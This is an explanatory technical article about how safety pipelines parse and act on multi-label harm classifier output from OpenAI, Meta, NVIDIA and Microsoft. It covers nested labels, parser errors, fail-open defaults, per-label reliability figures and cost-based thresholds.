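# How safety pipelines mishandle nested and co-occurring harm labels

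## What a safety classifier returns and what the pipeline does next

A safety classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text, and sometimes an image, contains any of a fixed list of harms, such as harassment, sexual content, or encouragement of suicide. Social media platforms run classifiers on users' posts, and chatbot companies run them on both users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Separate code then uses the classifier's output to block the message, send it to a human moderator, show a crisis line number, or let the message through. The classifier and this code together make up a safety pipeline.

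A classifier may return several labels for one message, and some of those labels may be special cases of others, as sexual content involving children is a special case of sexual content. The code then needs a way to determine which labels count, which matters most and whether one response is enough, and the pipeline can respond to the wrong label even when the classifier has assigned them all correctly.

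OpenAI has offered a classifier of this kind to outside developers since 2022. Its users include Grammarly, which uses it to check the output of its writing assistant, and ElevenLabs, which uses it to scan the output of its audio models (OpenAI, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024). The classifier makes a good running example because several of its thirteen labels are special cases of others.

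### Where the classifier sits

The two obvious places for a check in a chatbot are before the language model receives the user's message and after it has written a reply but before the user sees it. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, part of the manual for a toolkit that puts such checks around a language model, calls these "input rails" and "output rails". Some classifiers cover both positions. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small NVIDIA model that takes the user's prompt, an optional image and the reply together, and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe with an optional list of categories. It takes about 33 milliseconds on text, which is fast enough for a company to run it on every message.

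The classifier's position in the pipeline limits what the pipeline can still do. LiteLLM's *OpenAI Moderation*, the manual page for a gateway that forwards requests to language models, recommends checking user input before calling the model, so that a violating request returns an error and never reaches the model. OpenAI also lets developers request scores for the prompt and reply along with the reply. The model still writes its answer, and the application must check the scores before showing it. If the application streams the reply word by word, the scores arrive only after the whole text is finished, when the user may have already read it.

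A social network's pipeline may not include a language model. The classifier labels the post, and the pipeline then acts on the post, its author or both.

### From text to action

The classifier first returns a set of **scores**, each a number between 0 and 1 that expresses its confidence in one category of harm. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had calibrated its scores to reflect the probability that the content belongs in the category, so roughly eight in ten messages that score 0.8 for harassment should be harassment.

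A **label** is a harm category that the classifier marks as present or absent. A label counts as present if its score is at or above a set value, called the **threshold**. The labels marked present for one item make up its **label set**, which may be empty.

Rules then map the label set to an **action**: allow the item, warn about it, block it, send it to a person, offer crisis help, or report it to someone outside the company. An action weaker than the item calls for is an under-response, and a stronger one is an over-response. These rules belong to the application. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on Astroware AI's input classifier, states that the classifier supplies a signal and the application chooses whether to allow, block, log, ask for clarification, or route the prompt to a larger model or a human reviewer. A consumer chatbot and a research environment may reasonably set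 different thresholds on the same scores. OpenAI likewise tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, gives the example of a single frame from a war film. The image scores 0.86 for "violence" and 0.38 for "violence/graphic". The response marks "violence" true and the other twelve labels, including "violence/graphic", false. It also sets a field named "flagged" to true, as it does whenever any label is true. The resulting label set, just "violence", does not determine the action. A film archive would presumably allow the frame, and an app for small children might block it.

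Developers can use OpenAI's true-or-false flags or apply their own thresholds to the scores. OpenAI does not include its cutoffs in the response. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported an image flagged for violence at a score of only 0.35, and another participant noted that the cutoffs are not simply 0.5. OpenAI warns that policies built on the scores, such as custom thresholds, may need recalibration because it keeps updating the underlying model. A threshold of 0.5 is still a natural starting point, and *OpenAI moderation guardrail*, Mozilla.ai's guide to a wrapper around the service, gives it as the default.

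### OpenAI's thirteen labels

Six of the thirteen labels are general categories. The other seven are special cases, each named with its general category, a slash, and a word for the special case. The general category is the **parent label** and the special case is its **child label**.

| Parent label | What it covers | Child label | What the child adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| harassment | harassing language towards any target | harassment/threatening | violence or serious harm towards the target |
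| hate | hate based on race, gender, religion, disability and similar traits | hate/threatening | violence or serious harm towards the group |
| illicit | advice on committing illicit acts, such as shoplifting | illicit/violent | violence, or getting hold of a weapon |
| self-harm | promoting, encouraging or depicting suicide, cutting or eating disorders | self-harm/intent | a speaker who is harming himself or means to |
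| self-harm | (as above) | self-harm/instructions | encouragement to do it, or directions for doing it |
| sexual | content meant to arouse, or promoting sexual services | sexual/minors | a person under 18 |
| violence | death, violence or physical injury | violence/graphic | graphic detail |

The child labels began as a way to mark severity. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described an early version of the classifier with five general labels and three for the most severe kinds of sexual, hateful and violent content. They argued that a call to kill every member of a group can have different repercussions from a claim that the group is dishonest, and that a single "hate" label would hide the difference. They also found that the people who labeled the training examples disagreed less when they had subcategories to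 choose from.

Seven of the thirteen labels work only on text, and the service returns a score of 0 for each of them when it receives an image without text. "Sexual/minors" is one of the seven, but its parent label, "sexual", also works on images. An image without text can therefore trigger "sexual" but never "sexual/minors", and the 0 for "sexual/minors" means that the service did not check for it.

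### Several labels at once

Programmers who have worked with other classifiers may expect a single label per item. *Multiclass and multioutput algorithms*, from the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, distinguishes two types. A *multi-class* classifier assigns each item exactly one label. For example, it can label a fruit a pear or an apple, but not both. A *multi-label* classifier can assign any number of labels, from none to all of them, so it can label a document as being about religion, politics and finance at the same time. In effect, it makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label.

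OpenAI's service is multi-label, so its thirteen categories allow 2<sup>13</sup>, or 8,192, possible label sets. A multi-class classifier would have only thirteen possible answers, or fourteen with "none of these". Most of the 8,192 sets make no sense if the child labels really are special cases of their parents. A label set is **coherent** if it includes the parent of every child label in it. Each of the five parents with one child allows three coherent combinations (neither label, the parent alone, or both), and "self-harm", with two children, allows five. That leaves 3<sup>5</sup> × 5 = 1,215 coherent label sets, about 15% of the total. The early version that Markov and colleagues described had a separate output component for each label, to keep the categories from interfering with one another, but that design doesn't force the label set to be coherent.

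Labels that are present together on one item are **co-occurring labels**, whether or not one is a case of the other. "Violence/graphic" and "violence" are nested. Any graphic depiction of violence is a depiction of violence, so the presence of the child label implies the parent. "Harassment" and "violence" only overlap, so the presence of one doesn't make it certain whether the other applies. The frame from the war film shows violence but is not harassment, a stream of insults can be harassment without violence, and a death threat is plausibly both. Markov and colleagues give "I will kill you" as an example of text that they would label as violence.

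Markov and colleagues made their categories as mutually exclusive as possible to keep labeling consistent, but the labels still overlapped. In one batch of real traffic, selected as likely to contain harm, about 40% of samples had at least one label, while the shares for the five general categories add up to nearly 47%. Some samples must therefore have belonged to two or more general categories.

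OpenAI's definitions do not always nest a child label within its parent, even though the slash in the child's name implies that they do. "Self-harm" covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A message in which someone says he will kill himself tonight clearly fits "self-harm/intent", but it does not obviously do any of those three things. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the field-by-field reference for the service, defines "illicit/violent" to include advice on procuring any weapon, but advice on buying a hunting rifle legally need not be illicit. For most of the other pairs, the child's definition restates the parent's and adds a condition.

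### One message with five scores

Suppose a user writes a message in which he threatens his former partner and says he will then kill himself. The message and its scores are invented. Every threshold is 0.5, and the eight labels not shown score close to 0.

| Label | Score | At a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| harassment | 0.46 | absent |
| harassment/threatening | 0.62 | present |
| violence | 0.58 | present |
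| self-harm | 0.71 | present |
| self-harm/intent | 0.83 | present |

The label set has four members: "self-harm", its child "self-harm/intent", "harassment/threatening" and "violence". The set is not coherent because it includes "harassment/threatening" without its parent, "harassment", which scored 0.04 below its threshold. "Violence" overlaps with "harassment/threatening" but is neither its parent nor its child.

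Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. At that rate, a service that receives a million prompts a day would get 400 with such content.

The former partner and the writer may both be in danger here. The former partner needs someone to take the threat seriously, and the writer needs help. Much of the surrounding pipeline is designed to block messages, which provides neither. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, audited 17 sets of harm categories and found that twelve of OpenAI's thirteen categories describe a kind of content, while one, for self-harm, describes the state of the user. They also found that every classifier they examined produces a flag meant to block, filter or refuse. They were writing about children who disclose abuse to a chatbot, but their objection also applies to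 a man who announces his suicide, because suppressing his words does not reduce the danger. Besides suppression, OpenAI's own guide mentions routing messages for review and intervening with accounts.

Now put the message through a short set of rules, of the kind a developer might write for a social network:

```
if violence:
    blur the message behind a warning
else if harassment:
    if harassment/threatening:
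        send to a person
else if self-harm/intent:
    offer crisis help
```

"Violence" is present, so the pipeline blurs the message and stops, without having anyone review the threat or offer help. Moving the violence rule to the bottom produces a different failure. "Harassment" scores 0.46 and counts as absent, so the check for threats inside that branch never runs, even though the threat itself scored 0.62. The pipeline then reaches "self-harm/intent" and offers the writer crisis help, but does nothing for the former partner.

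Rules with the same weakness appear in vendors' teaching material, though this doesn't show how many deployed systems contain them. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a draft manual page, has a sample that checks four labels in turn (harassment, hate, sexual, violence) and stops at the first one present. Given the four labels above, it would stop at "violence" and reply, "I will not engage in any abusive or harmful behavior," ignoring the self-harm labels. A second sample uses scores and acts only above 0.7 for harassment, 0.6 for hate and 0.8 for violence. The invented message doesn't exceed any of these thresholds, so it would go on to the language model.

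## Reading every label the classifier returns

A parser turns a classifier's raw output into values a program can test. The rules that choose an action can use only those values, so if a badly written parser drops a correct label, the rules can't act on it. How a parser loses labels depends on the output format.

### Four output formats

OpenAI's service returns JSON, a text format for named values, containing an overall "flagged" value, thirteen true-or-false labels and thirteen confidence scores. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained as a classifier, so it returns its verdict as text. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the first line must read "safe" or "unsafe", and "unsafe" is followed by a line of category codes such as "S1,S2". NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) describes another language model, which returns JSON but lists all violated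 categories in a single string. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety checks four categories and, as Microsoft's *QuickStart* explains, returns a level for each that measures how severe the content is, not how confident the classifier is.

| Classifier | Overall verdict | Labels | Number for each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "flagged", true or false | 13 named true-or-false values | score from 0 to 1 |
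| Meta's Llama Guard | "safe" or "unsafe" | list of codes, from 14 by default | none |
| NVIDIA's safety guard | "safe" or "unsafe", for user and reply separately | list of names, from 23 by default | none |
| Azure AI Content Safety | none | 4 named categories | severity 0, 2, 4 or 6 (or 0 to 7) |

### Keeping only the overall flag

OpenAI's "flagged" value is true if any category is true, so of the 8,192 possible label sets, only the empty one makes it false. Code that keeps only the flag can't tell the other 8,191 apart, so it has to treat a still from a war film the same way as a suicide note. In *Moderations endpoint result is not flagged True as expected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted the result for "I want to hurt a woman. Give me a plan." The flag reduces five true labels in that result to a single "true": "hate", "hate/threatening", "harassment", "harassment/threatening",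 and "violence".

The flag may also be inconsistent with the labels. In one forum thread, a user recalled results in which categories were true but the flag was false. The user gave no example, and the thread concerns an older model, but a parser can easily guard against this by computing the OR of the labels itself.

Several widely available integrations reduce the labels to a single yes or no. NeMo Guardrails, the NVIDIA toolkit whose samples appeared above, has a function that parses Llama Guard's reply into a verdict and a list of violated policies. A second function then maps the result for a chatbot's reply to one true-or-false value that determines whether to block it (NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.llama_guard.actions* documents both). The toolkit's general content safety check also returns the violations alongside the verdict in one version of its source code, but the function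 that decides whether to block a reply doesn't use them. Developers can write rules that use the list, but the standard behavior only decides whether to block.

This makes faults harder to trace. A user named venki-lfc reported on NeMo Guardrails' public bug tracker that the software blocked every conversation, even one that began with "Hi". The error message named the check that had blocked the reply but gave no harm category. The report is marked "cannot reproduce", and the parsing may not be the cause.

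LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, now reports more about flagged text than it used to. Its older moderation chain, which still ships in the langchain-classic package, replaces any flagged text with the sentence "Text was found that violates OpenAI's content policy." The current version names all flagged categories in its refusal, but the developer must choose one behavior for all of them: end the run, raise an error, or replace the text. The man who threatens his former partner and himself would by default get a refusal listing his violations. Raising an error is better for an application that may receive messages like his, because the error object carries the full moderation result (LangChain's *OpenAIModerationError*), and the developer's code can then offer crisis help.

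The LiteLLM gateway treats two classifiers differently. Its OpenAI integration blocks the request and returns the violated categories with their scores. A published copy of its Llama Guard integration searches the reply for the word "unsafe" and, if it finds the word, returns only "Violated content safety policy", omitting the category codes on the reply's second line.

### Matching codes and names

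Code that keeps the full list of labels can still search it incorrectly. For the invented message, Llama Guard might return "unsafe" on the first line and "S1,S11" on the second, for violent crimes and self-harm. A program that checks whether the second line equals "S11" would miss the self-harm label. A program that checks whether the line contains "S1" would find the violent crimes label, but it would also report violent crimes for a message labeled only S10, S11, S12, S13 or S14, because those codes all begin with "S1".

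The verdict has the same problem, since "unsafe" contains "safe". The first rule listed for a keyword parser in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers* is that a response containing "safe" is safe. NVIDIA's own code presumably compares whole words, but a developer who copied the rules in that order with an ordinary text search would read "unsafe" as safe and let everything through.

Matching category names can also produce errors. NVIDIA's safety guard has the categories "Sexual" and "Sexual (minor)", so a search for the first also finds the second. The sample prompt lists "Guns and Illegal Weapons", but the sample reply has the name in lower case, so a case-sensitive comparison would miss it. Splitting the returned string at its commas, trimming spaces, and comparing whole names without regard to case fixes both problems. Developers who supply their own category names should keep commas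 out of them.

Even the name of the field can vary. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the parser looks for the list under "Violated Categories", but the newer model returns it under "Safety Categories". Code written from the parser's documentation would find the verdict but miss the categories.

NVIDIA's format is also ambiguous because one list of categories covers both sides of the conversation. In its sample, a user asks in Hindi for an AK-47 for self-defense and the chatbot refuses. The model rates the user's message unsafe and the reply safe, and lists "guns and illegal weapons". A pipeline that attached the list to the reply would record a refusal as weapons content. If both sides were unsafe, the list wouldn't show which categories applied to which side. Classifying the user's message before the reply exists at least shows which categories apply to that message.

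### Whether the order means anything

None of the four vendors documents that label order indicates severity, so the first code in a list may not be the most serious. Meta asks only for a "comma-separated list of violated categories", and NVIDIA's description is much the same. Microsoft's sample output lists categories alphabetically, from hate to violence. OpenAI returns named values in a JSON object, which by definition has no order.

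If Llama Guard writes its codes in numerical order, the first code is just the one with the lowest number. A reply of "S2,S4" would then list non-violent crimes, such as fraud, before child exploitation. The numbering also differs between companies, so S7 is privacy in Meta's list and sexual content involving minors in NVIDIA's.

*Llama Guard*, Mozilla.ai's guide to a wrapper in its any-guardrail library, states that the wrapper keeps all codes in order of first appearance and removes duplicates. This preserves what the model wrote, but a program still needs its own severity order to pick out the most serious finding.

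### Codes the parser doesn't know

Meta lets developers change the categories in Llama Guard's prompt, so a parser with a fixed table will eventually encounter a code that isn't in it. Mozilla.ai's wrapper keeps unknown codes and leaves their descriptions blank, so additions to the category list remain visible.

By contrast, Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its models, at one stage discarded every label if any was unknown. Its code translated Llama Guard's codes into OpenAI's category names and originally raised an error if it met an unknown code. Meta's *update as per comments*, a change to that code, replaced the error with a logged warning and a result that marks the whole item safe. In a comment, a programmer explains that nobody knows what the invalid codes might map to. That is a fair reason not to translate the unknown code, but the change also discards the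 known ones. A reply of "S11,S15" would be marked safe because S15 is unknown, even though S11 is the code for self-harm.

The safe result also had a score of 1.0 for every category, even though all its labels were false. An application that applied its own thresholds would have treated a harmless message as certain to contain every harm on the list. Meta later dropped the translation and returned the classifier's own categories, which made the output incompatible with OpenAI's format.

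### Missing results and errors

A classifier can also fail to return a result. A pipeline **fails open** if it then lets the item through and **fails closed** if it blocks the item. Developers can easily make a pipeline fail open by accident, because many programming languages let them supply a default for a missing value, and the convenient default is "false" or 0.

When a developer requests moderation along with a generated reply, OpenAI may return an error object instead of the scores, and it tells developers to check the result's type before reading it. OpenAI's samples stop if they find an error. NVIDIA's sample for the standalone service treats a missing flag as false, so a developer who reused that line on an error object would get "not flagged". In the version of NeMo Guardrails mentioned above, the function that decides on blocking also treats a missing verdict as "allowed".

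The code samples in Microsoft's *QuickStart* handle a missing category differently. The C# sample substitutes a severity of 0, so a category the service never checked looks the same as one it found harmless. The Python sample has no default and would crash. A category can be missing in normal use because a request may ask for only some of the four categories. A developer can also tell the service to skip the harm analysis once a text matches a blocklist, the developer's own list of forbidden terms (Microsoft's *Text Operations*). If the severities are then missing, the C# sample prints zeros for a text that contains a forbidden term.

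A reply may look normal even when the check has failed. A response posted on Microsoft's community site contains the message "The contents are not filtered", an empty set of filter results, and a finish reason of "stop", which usually means the model completed its answer. Code that looks for a category marked as filtered would find none and display the text.

Classifiers that write text can have their replies cut off, because developers cap the length in tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. The older NeMo Guardrails code set a default cap of three tokens, enough for "unsafe" but hardly for a list of codes. The default is now 1,024, according to NVIDIA's *Content Safety*, but a model that uses all its tokens on reasoning returns nothing, which the parser typically treats as unsafe. NVIDIA's tutorial for its safety guard sets the cap at 50. A reply naming many of the 23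 categories could exceed that and lose the closing brace of its JSON, which then wouldn't parse.

LiteLLM searches the classifier's reply for "unsafe", so it fails open when the reply is empty, garbled, or says "Unsafe" with a capital letter. Mozilla.ai's Llama Guard wrapper ignores case but also counts any reply without the word as valid. It keeps the raw text, so an application can check the reply itself. Failing closed is safer in most of these cases, but during an outage it would also block people writing to ask for help.

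Some labels are missing because the developer didn't ask for them. A sample configuration for OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit lists four categories to check: "hate", "violence", "self-harm" and "sexual". It omits "harassment" and all seven child labels. The toolkit checks every category if the developer lists none. Microsoft's sample for using Azure's classifier with LangChain omits one of the four categories, "Sexual".

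A parser cannot detect that a correctly formatted answer is wrong. In September 2023, OpenAI's service returned incorrect scores until the company restored an earlier version the next day. If a pipeline stores each raw response with the time and the model's name, it can at least find the affected items and reclassify them.

### When one flag is enough

A rule that blocks whatever the classifier flags takes one line, has no branches to put in the wrong order, and covers categories that the vendor adds later. An old result in Ben's thread has eleven labels, but not "illicit" or "illicit/violent". A rule that named only those eleven would miss the two new ones.

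OpenAI returns all thirteen values whether or not a pipeline reads them, and checking them takes almost no time. A classifier that writes its answer as text takes longer to write a list than a single word, so asking it for only one label does save time.

The flag is enough when every harm leads to the same action and nobody needs to know the reason. A recipe site, for example, can reasonably use it to reject comments and invite the writers to try again. A site needs more than the flag if self-harm requires a different response from spam or insults, or if someone has to investigate a complaint. In *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, a developer of a support bot in Brazil described blocking everything flagged, until a customer wrote that the time clock had failed to register some employees. OpenAI's service had flagged the message with a score of 0.356 for violence, probably because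 the Portuguese verb for clocking in also means "to beat". The developer could not have learned anything about the cause from the flag alone.

OpenAI recommends starting with the flag for a first decision, then using the categories and scores for routing, logs and human review. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for OpenAI's service returns one verdict and the highest score, along with every category and the raw response, so a developer can decide by the verdict alone and still keep the other results.

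### A parser that keeps everything

The pseudocode below handles all four formats. "Expected" is the list of labels the application recognizes, and "hits" are labels that a format includes only when they are present, as Llama Guard's does.

```
function parse(raw, format, expected):
    result = {raw: raw, verdict: "unknown", labels: {}, errors: []}

    if raw contains an error object:  add it to result.errors
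    if raw is empty or cut off:       add "incomplete" to result.errors

    if the format has an overall verdict:
        if raw contains a valid one:  result.verdict = that verdict
        else:                         add "no verdict" to result.errors

    for each category entry in raw:        # split lists at the commas
        name = the whole name, trimmed, in lower case
        result.labels[name] = {
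            present:  true if the format lists only hits,
                      else the true-or-false value, or none
            score:    the score, or none
            severity: the severity, or none
            known:    is name in expected?
        }
        if the service could not check this label on this input:
            result.labels[name].present = "not checked"

    for each name in expected that is not in result.labels:
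        if the format lists only hits and result.errors is empty:
            result.labels[name] = {present: false}
        else:
            result.labels[name] = {present: "not checked"}

    if result.verdict disagrees with the labels:
        add "verdict and labels disagree" to result.errors

    return result
```

The value "not checked" distinguishes a missing result from a harmless one. For OpenAI's service, the parser can set this value using a field that lists which input types, text or image, each score covers. Azure returns no true-or-false values, so "present" stays empty until the application compares the severity with its own limit.

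The parser never chooses an action. It keeps unknown codes in the label set with the known ones. It also returns any error together with the labels that arrived with it, so a reply cut off after "S11" still yields the self-harm label. For the invented message in OpenAI's format, the parser returns the score for "harassment" along with the four labels that are present.

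## How far each label can be trusted

Even if a parser keeps every label intact, the labels that reach the rules can be wrong, because the classifier makes mistakes, and makes more of them on some labels than on others. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier did worse on each of the seven child labels, which mostly mark the more serious cases, than on that label's parent. A pipeline that reserves its strongest actions for child labels may therefore be basing those actions on some of its least reliable evidence.

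### OpenAI's figures for its thirteen labels

**Precision** is the share of flagged messages that belong in the category. **Recall** is the share of messages in the category that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. To judge a label without choosing a threshold, testers calculate both numbers at every threshold, plot precision against recall, and measure the area under the curve. A perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier that guesses at random scores roughly the category's share of the test messages, which is 0.05 if one message in twenty belongs to the category.

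OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives this area for every label. The document dates from June 2026, but OpenAI ran the tests on text from public sources when it released the model in September 2024.

| Parent label | Area | Child label | Area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harassment | 0.832 | harassment/threatening | 0.637 | 0.195 |
| self-harm | 0.841 | self-harm/instructions | 0.673 | 0.168 |
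| hate | 0.790 | hate/threatening | 0.711 | 0.079 |
| sexual | 0.950 | sexual/minors | 0.872 | 0.078 |
| violence | 0.875 | violence/graphic | 0.822 | 0.053 |
| illicit | 0.747 | illicit/violent | 0.725 | 0.022 |
| self-harm | 0.841 | self-harm/intent | 0.826 | 0.015 |

The four lowest figures all belong to child labels. The lowest is for "harassment/threatening", the only label on the invented message that shows the former partner is under threat. But serious labels don't all have low figures. "Sexual/minors" has the third-highest of the thirteen, and the figure for "self-harm/intent" is almost as high as its parent's.

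A developer can't use the table to find out how often a "true" from OpenAI is right, because the area averages over all thresholds and OpenAI doesn't publish precision at its own cutoffs. The table also leaves out images and doesn't separate results by language.

### Rare harms produce mostly false alarms

Some of the gap between parent and child labels may arise because child labels are rarer. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the messages in a category and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. If the category makes up 10% of messages, 91% of the classifier's flags are correct. At 0.17% of messages, only 13% are correct, and at 0.03%, fewer than 3% are. The classifier is equally good at telling the messages apart in all three cases, but its precision and the area under its precision-recall curve fall as the category gets rarer.

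A child label can't be more common than its parent, so it would tend to score lower even if the classifier recognized it just as well. OpenAI doesn't report the number of test examples for each label, so nobody outside the company can work out how much of the gap is due to rarity. The cause hardly matters to someone running a pipeline, because if threats are rare in the traffic, most threat flags will be false unless the classifier is extremely good.

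The two small percentages in the example come from Markov and colleagues, who found hate in 0.17% of a random sample of OpenAI's traffic in 2022 and threatening hate in 0.03%. The table below lists the frequencies they found alongside areas under the curve for their finished classifier on public text and for experimental versions on OpenAI's own traffic.

| Label in 2022 | Share of random samples | Area, public text | Area, OpenAI's traffic |
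|---|---|---|---|
| sexual | 1.49% | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| sexual, involving minors | 0.24% | 0.764 | 0.911 |
| hate | 0.17% | 0.797 | 0.843 |
| hate, threatening | 0.03% | 0.727 | 0.851 |
| violence | 0.48% | 0.737 | 0.640 |
| violence, extremely graphic | 0.25% | 0.606 | 0.443 |

On public text, every child label did worse than its parent, as in the newer figures. On OpenAI's traffic, threatening hate did slightly better than hate, although it was less than a fifth as common in the random sample. A rare and serious label can therefore be as reliable as its parent. Threatening hate may have done better because threats use more recognizable words than insults do.

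Training data makes a large difference too. When Markov and colleagues trained a model only on public text, its area for self-harm on OpenAI's traffic was 0.063, which is close to useless. After they added 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labeled messages from that traffic, the figure rose to 0.621. The published figures may not hold for a developer whose users write very differently from the people in OpenAI's data.

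Errors also fall unevenly across the people mentioned in messages. An early version of the classifier labeled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues reduced the problem with synthetic examples but couldn't eliminate it. They warned that the word "gay" might still raise the hate score and that "her" might still raise the sexual score.

### Spotting a harm is easier than naming it

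A classifier may correctly find a message unsafe but attach the wrong label. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured detection and labeling separately in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They collected 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets and relabeled them under 15 categories of harm. About 35% of the unsafe conversations belonged to more than one category. Three language models labeled the conversations first, and people decided when the models didn't all agree on both the safety verdict and the categories. This happened for 12,327 conversations (38%), so the correct label is often debatable.

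The results use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number and is low if either of them is low. (It is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R).) For Meta's Llama Guard 3, in its version with 8 billion parameters, the scores were:

| Llama Guard 3 | F1 for finding unsafe items | F1 for categories, all decisions pooled | F1 for categories, each counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| as Meta released it | 69.9% | 13.8% | 3.9% |
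| after further training on the 15 categories | 90.5% | 70.4% | 68.8% |
| the same, on two datasets left out of training | 66.1% | 46.4% | 28.9% |

The first row is not a fair test of Llama Guard, because Meta trained it on a different list of categories. The other two rows are more informative, because even after training on these exact categories, the model was about 20 points worse at naming harms than at finding them. On text from unfamiliar sources it got worse at both, and the score that counts each category equally fell furthest. Common categories dominate the pooled score, so the gap between 46.4% and 28.9% suggests that performance dropped most on the less common ones.

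Images are even harder to categorize. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard 4 on a set of images. It got an F1 of 55% for finding the unsafe ones but named the right category for only 7%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored 74% and 49% on the same images. F1 and accuracy are different measures, so the gap between each model's two scores is only a rough guide. But a rule that depends on an image's category would have failed most of the time with Llama Guard 4.

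Yu and colleagues also removed half the categories from each list and tested whether models could detect harms that no longer fitted any category. Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini tended to assign such harms to one of the remaining categories. Gemini's F1 on this task ranged from 15% to 43% across datasets. A label may therefore be just the nearest one available. If a vendor has no category for blackmail, for example, the pipeline may receive "harassment" instead and respond to that.

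### Getting every label right at once

Per-label figures also understate how often the whole label set is wrong. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable language models that classify text under a developer's written policies. In one test, OpenAI supplied several policies together and counted a text as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all of them. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%. OpenAI's internal model for the same job, Safety Reasoner, reached 52.2%, and its general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking reached 43.2%.

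Even numbers this low are compatible with decent performance on each policy. If a model's errors are independent and it is right 95% of the time on each of fifteen policies, it will get all fifteen right for about 46% of texts. With only five policies, 86% on each would give about the same result. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many policies it used.

The report also gives both gpt-oss-safeguard models an F1 of 82.9% on the dataset that OpenAI released with its 2022 paper. The gap between this and the 46.3% doesn't show that the model improves when it has one task at a time, because the texts are different and F1 doesn't require a model to get several policies right on the same text. F1 can also hide differences that might matter in a pipeline. Safety Reasoner scored 82.8% on the 2022 dataset, practically a tie, but beat the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model by almost nine points on the stricter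 test.

The stricter test matters more when the rules compare labels with one another or stop at the first match, because one wrong label can then change the action even when all the others are right. It matters less when the rules use only one or two labels, since errors in the other labels don't affect the action. OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worthwhile for complex risks.

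### Labels that can't fire on an image

Some labels are unreliable simply because the service doesn't check them, as with "sexual/minors" when an image is sent without text. The forum user whose image was flagged for violence at 0.35 posted the complete scores in *Understanding category_scores moderation values*. All seven text-only labels scored exactly 0, while "sexual", which the service did check, scored about 0.0001. The user was considering "zero tolerance" for "sexual/minors" and harassment. For images sent without text, that rule would never flag anything at any threshold above 0.

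Adding a caption to the picture doesn't help, because the service then returns a "sexual/minors" score based only on the caption. That score is probably slightly above 0.

OpenAI tells developers never to submit known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and not to send suspected material to its general moderation model. Its *Build with child safety in mind* recommends two other kinds of tool. Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of an image with the fingerprints of known abuse images. It still works after someone has resized or compressed the file, but it can't recognize new images. For those, OpenAI points to dedicated classifiers, such as those from the nonprofit Thorn and from Google. Because developers mustn't submit known CSAM, a pipeline has to run hash matching before it calls the general service, rather than wait for that service to flag sexual content and then check for children.

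In November 2026 OpenAI released its own dedicated image classifier, free to organizations it approves. Applicants need a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). It needs a separate request because OpenAI doesn't include it among the scores developers can get with a chatbot's reply.

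OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, which would nearly double the precision. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports results from two early users, which used different measures. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, and at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban.

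The classifier's miss rate varies widely across racial groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that its main signal caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported. It therefore missed about 39% of the images in the first group, two and a half to four times the rate in the others. A single overall recall figure would have hidden this gap. They credit OpenAI for publishing these figures and note that other developers of such classifiers release none that are comparable, so nobody can tell whether theirs do better.

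### Setting a threshold from costs

A pipeline still needs a threshold for acting on an imperfect score. Even a threshold of 0.5 reflects an assumption about how bad false positives are relative to false negatives.

Let *s* be the score, and suppose it equals the probability that the label really applies. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, meaning that the pipeline acts on a message it should have left alone, and let *M* be the cost of a miss. If the pipeline acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *s*, so its expected cost is (1 − *s*)*F*. If it does nothing, its expected cost is *sM*. Acting is cheaper when

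*sM* > (1 − *s*)*F*,

and solving for *s* gives the threshold

*t* = *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. It is 0.5 if the two are equally bad, 1/51 (about 0.02) if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.8 if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss.

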